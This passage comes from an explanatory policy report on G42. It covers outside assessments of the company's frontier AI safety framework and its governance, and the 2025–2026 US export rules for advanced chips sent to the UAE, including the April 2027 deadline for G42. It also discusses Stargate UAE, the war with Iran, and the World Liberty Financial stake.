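A Frontier AI Governance Board made up entirely of G42 officials is responsible for oversight. Its four members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews the most capable models, investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to G42's executive leadership, which also approves changes to the framework. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board, according to The National's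 *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). Jackson had worked at Inception and was on the team behind the original Jais, so he knows the technology well but is not an outsider to it.

### How the framework compares

On paper, G42's framework compares well with other companies' safety policies. METR looked for nine common elements in the policies of 12 companies, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development and plans for updates. Only the policies of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all nine. However, METR checked whether each element was present, not how strong it was. It had also advised G42 on the text, so it is unsurprising that the framework includes the elements METR considers standard.

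SaferAI applied a more demanding test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scoring the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and two others reviewed the scores. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

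| Area | G42 | Median of 12 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |

G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, almost entirely because of its governance score. With a median governance score, it would have had about 20 percent overall, level with Google DeepMind. It scored well for describing its board and for saying what information it would share and with whom. Like every other company, it scored close to zero for identifying kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed.

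Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. They publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them, but the conflict of interest remains because an organisation that helps to write a document will tend to include what it thinks such documents need. They also scored only the text, not whether companies do what they promise. They suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to publish for developers outside the frontier, who face less pressure to carry them out. That fits G42's position in 2025, when its models were far from either threshold.

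G42 scored 90 percent for sharing information with peers and government, one of its best marks, partly because it promises to give the UAE government more detailed information than it gives others. This is a less useful outside check than it would be elsewhere, because the government's national security adviser is G42's chairman.

G42 argues that a company should set its rules before it needs them. Xiao wrote in the transparency report that strong governance "is not an afterthought. It is a prerequisite", and that the company welcomes scrutiny. In its launch statement, G42 (2025) presented clear risk thresholds, independent audits and public reporting as proof of its commitment. The argument for setting rules early is persuasive, because a pause clause is easiest to write when no valuable product is at stake, and G42 now has a public text that critics can hold it to. The audits and reporting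 are less convincing so far.

### Other companies' models and missing results

The framework covers G42's own models. Its testing rules refer to "our models" and "a given G42 model", and they do not make clear who is responsible for a joint project such as Jais 2 or K2 Think. They do not require G42 to test models that customers run on its computers. For instance, OpenAI would be responsible for testing its own models at Stargate UAE.

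This is the framework's biggest limitation, because the most capable models in G42's data centres are likely to be other companies'. Two other sets of G42 rules also don't cover tenants who rent computing power and bring their own models. One is a checklist of more than 40 questions for AI that G42 buys for its own use. The other, called "flow-down requirements", passes some duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, to those who use G42's models.

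G42 has a separate assurance scheme for its infrastructure, which it wants to offer to the countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. The scheme is meant to build compliance and transparency into the computing layer. This suits a hosting company better than a testing regime does, because a host can control who uses its machines and guard the weights stored on them more easily than it can evaluate a customer's model. But the scheme offers a different kind of protection and does not include the framework's thresholds or pause clause.

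There is little evidence that G42 has carried out its promises. The framework calls for an outside review every year, and G42's rollout plan allowed six months to set up governance and another six to expand safeguards and testing. The transparency report came out in October 2025, during the second phase. It lists policies, committees and training, and says 92 percent of full-time staff had completed a course on AI risks and ethics. It also describes an anonymous hotline, run by an outside company, for reporting concerns.

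However, it gives no result for any model against either threshold. It reports no audit findings either, and describes audits as something "we will conduct". Its highest oversight body, the Responsible AI Executive Council, had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much. G42 appears to have published no threshold evaluation or outside audit since, though it may have done the work privately. Most of its models would probably have passed the shortcut test easily, but publishing even that result would have taken little effort and shown that the process works.

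G42 does not seem to have revised the framework. The later online edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not for G42's. This is weak evidence, because most of the other companies' policies have no version number there either, and a company can review a text without changing it. An update would still be useful, at least to clarify whether autonomy is now a threshold and how security level 4 differs from level 3.

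G42 also supports safety work outside the company. With Microsoft and MBZUAI, it set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi to support research and include regions that debates about AI often neglect, especially the Global South. G42 says the foundation is independent of its founders and "poised to be" among the largest institutes of its kind, but gives no budget or headcount. In July 2026, G42 also joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. Among its partners in these efforts, Microsoft is a G42 shareholder, Nvidia supplies its chips and MBZUAI helps build its models. All three have useful expertise, but they also have a stake in G42's success, so neither the foundation nor the alliance can replace the outside audit that G42 has promised.

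## Chip access, the Abu Dhabi campus and the April 2027 deadline, May 2025 to December 2026

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days later Trump unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi far bigger than the rule's standard national cap would have allowed. G42 will build this UAE–US AI Campus and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice Kenya's peak electricity demand, on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a cloud service there to respond quickly.

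The announcement gave no chip numbers. Reuters reported that month that the two governments had a preliminary understanding covering up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest.

The White House said that in return the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Emiratis also promised to prevent diversion, which means passing chips or computing power to anyone the US government would have refused. They agreed to work with the US to check customers' identities, and to reserve the campus's computing power for big American cloud companies and other approved providers.

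### The first licences

Exporters still needed licences to ship chips under the agreement, and Microsoft was the first to get one. In November 2025 it disclosed that in September the Commerce Department had approved shipments equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 under Biden. The A100 dates from 2020, and it would take far fewer of the latest chips to provide the same computing power.

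Later that November the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. It gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, the same allowance. G42 could now own chips, whereas under its 2024 deal with Microsoft it could only use chips that Microsoft controlled.

G42 would need other companies' chips, or a bigger allowance than 35,000 GB300s, to fill a 200-megawatt data centre. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 graphics processors, and each rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts. But Nvidia uses the name GB300 both for a single processor and for a module with two. If the department was counting processors, 35,000 would fill about 486 racks and draw 68 megawatts, which cooling and other overheads in Abu Dhabi's heat might bring to nearly 90. If it was counting modules, the chips would draw about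 136 megawatts, or roughly 175 with overheads.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual licences for a few favoured buyers, under a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exceptions to its licensing rules their buyers can use. The UAE had been in two groups associated with concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. BIS removed it from both and put it in group A:5, most of whose members are close American allies.

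This promotion would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for AI chips too. According to the law firm Covington, BIS was enforcing that requirement only for certain groups of countries, including the missile group that the UAE had just left, and for companies based in, or with parent companies in, China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE as an exception. A seller still needs a licence to send advanced chips there unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved-entity list.

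| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Eligible for the exception covering other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
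| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they may apply for approval | No, but they may apply for approval | Not applicable |

BIS set no limit on the number of chips that listed companies can receive. Unlike the American companies' entries, G42's does not cover all of its subsidiaries. Khazna, for example, can construct the buildings but is not listed to receive the chips.

### What "US company" means

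G42's and Core42's places on the list expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply for approval to stay on the list. BIS did not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

G42 could set up a company in Delaware within days, but that would change little about who controls it. Moving its headquarters would be a bigger step, and selling a majority stake to Americans would be bigger still. BIS could also judge G42 by its ultimate parent, as it does with Chinese companies. Even if G42 met whichever test BIS chose, it would apparently still need BIS to act, because the expiry clause has no exception for a company that has become American.

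G42's fallback is to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide, and BIS has another five to tell the applicant. G42 would need to apply by about 2 March to be sure of an answer before the deadline. The same officials could approve G42 without any change of ownership, so the deadline may be less strict than it looks. If they refused, G42 could keep the chips it already had, and exporters could still apply for individual licences, as they did in 2025.

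Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in July that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. In September, Bloomberg reported that the options also included American majority owners or a new entity in the United States. The talks were preliminary and G42 had made no final decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

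A minority sale would leave Tahnoun in control, and so might a new American entity if he or his companies owned it. Only a majority sale would clearly end his control, and even then the new owners would depend on his government for land, power and much of their business. Abu Dhabi seems unlikely to give up its national AI champion just to avoid applying for licences. It looks more likely to choose a structure that counts as American under BIS's rules but leaves Emirati influence largely intact.

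### The November 2026 rule

Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics feared G42 could rent its new computing power to Beijing. Renting lets a customer in China use chips in Abu Dhabi without having to smuggle them out. Under the rules in force that July, a chip supplier needed a licence if it knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial renting was much less restricted.

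The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before supplying chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies with a parent there. A data centre's operator needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

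These limits apply in the UAE, and being on the approved list does not exempt G42. The July rule kept the controls in part 744 of the export regulations, which cover how buyers use American technology, and BIS added the new restriction to the same part.

The threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, or three or four racks of GB300s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

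The effect on the UAE's basic licence requirement is less clear. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied in July on a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has now formally rescinded. Its summary of the November rule names five countries that newly need licences, and the UAE is not among them. But BIS describes these as additions to "current license requirements", which in practice included the UAE's. In July, it also wrote a separate requirement for weaker chips directly into the UAE rule. Requiring licences for weaker chips but not for the strongest would make no sense, so BIS most likely meant to keep both requirements.

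### OpenAI and Stargate UAE

In October 2023, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati finance, energy, health care and public services, using Microsoft's cloud. G42 was still removing Chinese hardware at the time. In May 2025, a week after Trump's visit, the companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster on the new campus. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank would also take part.

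G42 has moved from selling OpenAI's services to building the computing infrastructure that runs them. This role is fairly secure because OpenAI and Oracle are on the approved list, which lets them receive chips in the UAE without licences or an expiry date. They could continue to equip the site even if G42 lost its own authorisation in April 2027. The deadline therefore threatens G42's ambition to own chips and sell computing power through Core42 more than it threatens the campus.

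The project costs $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

### The war with Iran

American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran started a war in February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map that purportedly showed the site's location, which had not been public, and a caption saying that nothing could be hidden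 from Iran. Two sources told Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also targeted.

State-backed companies kept working on the campus at the height of the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to people cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But in September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan. Four of them said it would probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus with a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. They were also adding missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design.

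G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. Current work could be on schedule even while officials redrew plans for the other 4 gigawatts, because the first phase was going ahead with only some modifications, according to two of Reuters' sources. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or what it would cost. Spreading the computing power across more sites would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but there would be more places to guard against spies and thieves.

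In June, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (TradeArabia, 2026) reported that the first phase was expected to start operating at the end of the year. On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. That capacity is one-fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. The completed buildings do not prove that any chips are running. Before customers can use the site, operators have to install the racks, connect power, cooling and networks, and test thousands of machines together.

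### The dispute over Gulf computing

Supporters of the deal argue that the UAE will build AI data centres anyway, so the United States should make sure they run on American technology. A country that depends on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud has to consider how the United States will react before it helps China, and G42's removal of Huawei equipment suggests that this pressure can work. The Gulf also has money and energy to spare, while American developers often wait years for power. Talal Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, said the July change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

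The threat that the UAE would otherwise turn to China for chips was weaker than it sounded in 2025, because Huawei could have replaced only some of the American supply and could not have filled the campus. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. That was less than half the number the UAE was discussing with Washington.

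Diversion is the most familiar worry and probably the most manageable. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the deal, argued that an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks, which weigh more than a tonne each. Counting racks works against smuggling but cannot detect remote use, so enforcing the November rule depends on operators finding out who really owns their customers and on BIS checking their records.

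A thief could copy a model's weights without removing any hardware. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights, so their protection in Abu Dhabi depends mainly on contracts and the companies' own security. G42's safety framework does not cover its tenants' models. Even if OpenAI uses Stargate UAE only to answer users' questions, it has to keep usable weights there. It could limit the damage from a theft by keeping its strongest models in the United States, but the campus would then be less valuable to the Emiratis.

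Even perfect security would not answer the political objection. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and its government has targeted activists and journalists. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote to his staff in 2025 that authoritarian governments could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Having American companies operate much of the campus would limit this risk, but the July rule also lets the UAE's own agencies, including its armed forces, receive advanced chips without licences. American controls are designed mainly to keep the technology from China and do much less to restrict how the Emirati state uses it at home.

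### MGX and World Liberty Financial

Tahnoun also has interests in American AI outside G42, through MGX. MGX was one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate, the American data centre project, along with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it joined a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. In January 2026 it took 15 percent of TikTok's new American business. These investments help the UAE keep its promise to put money into American AI, and they give American companies a reason to want good relations with Abu Dhabi.

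On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoun also agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal on 31 January 2026. It reported that the buyer paid half up front, with $187 million going to Trump family entities, and that Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. MGX also used World Liberty's digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty announced the use of USD1 in May 2025, and could earn tens of millions of dollars a year in interest on the reserves behind that $2 billion.

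Critics accused Trump of a conflict of interest because his family was taking money from a man whose company needed his administration's permission to buy chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called it corruption and demanded that the administration reverse its chip decisions. World Liberty said the transaction had nothing to do with chips and Trump had no part in it. Trump said he did not know about the investment and his sons handled such matters.

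The order of events does not prove that Tahnoun bought the chip approvals. The administration had other reasons to grant them, including the promised investment and its wish to sell American AI abroad. Humain received the same allowance as G42 without a known stake in World Liberty. However, the Trump family also has business ties in Saudi Arabia, which weakens the comparison. The New York Times investigated the Binance and chip deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that either was explicitly offered in return for the other.

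Even without a bargain, there was a conflict of interest, because the president's family stood to gain from a man who needed favourable decisions from the president's government. Congress and the public could not take the World Liberty stake into account when the Commerce Department approved G42's chips in November 2025, because nobody had disclosed it. They had known about it for five months by July 2026, when BIS lifted the limit on how many chips G42 could buy.
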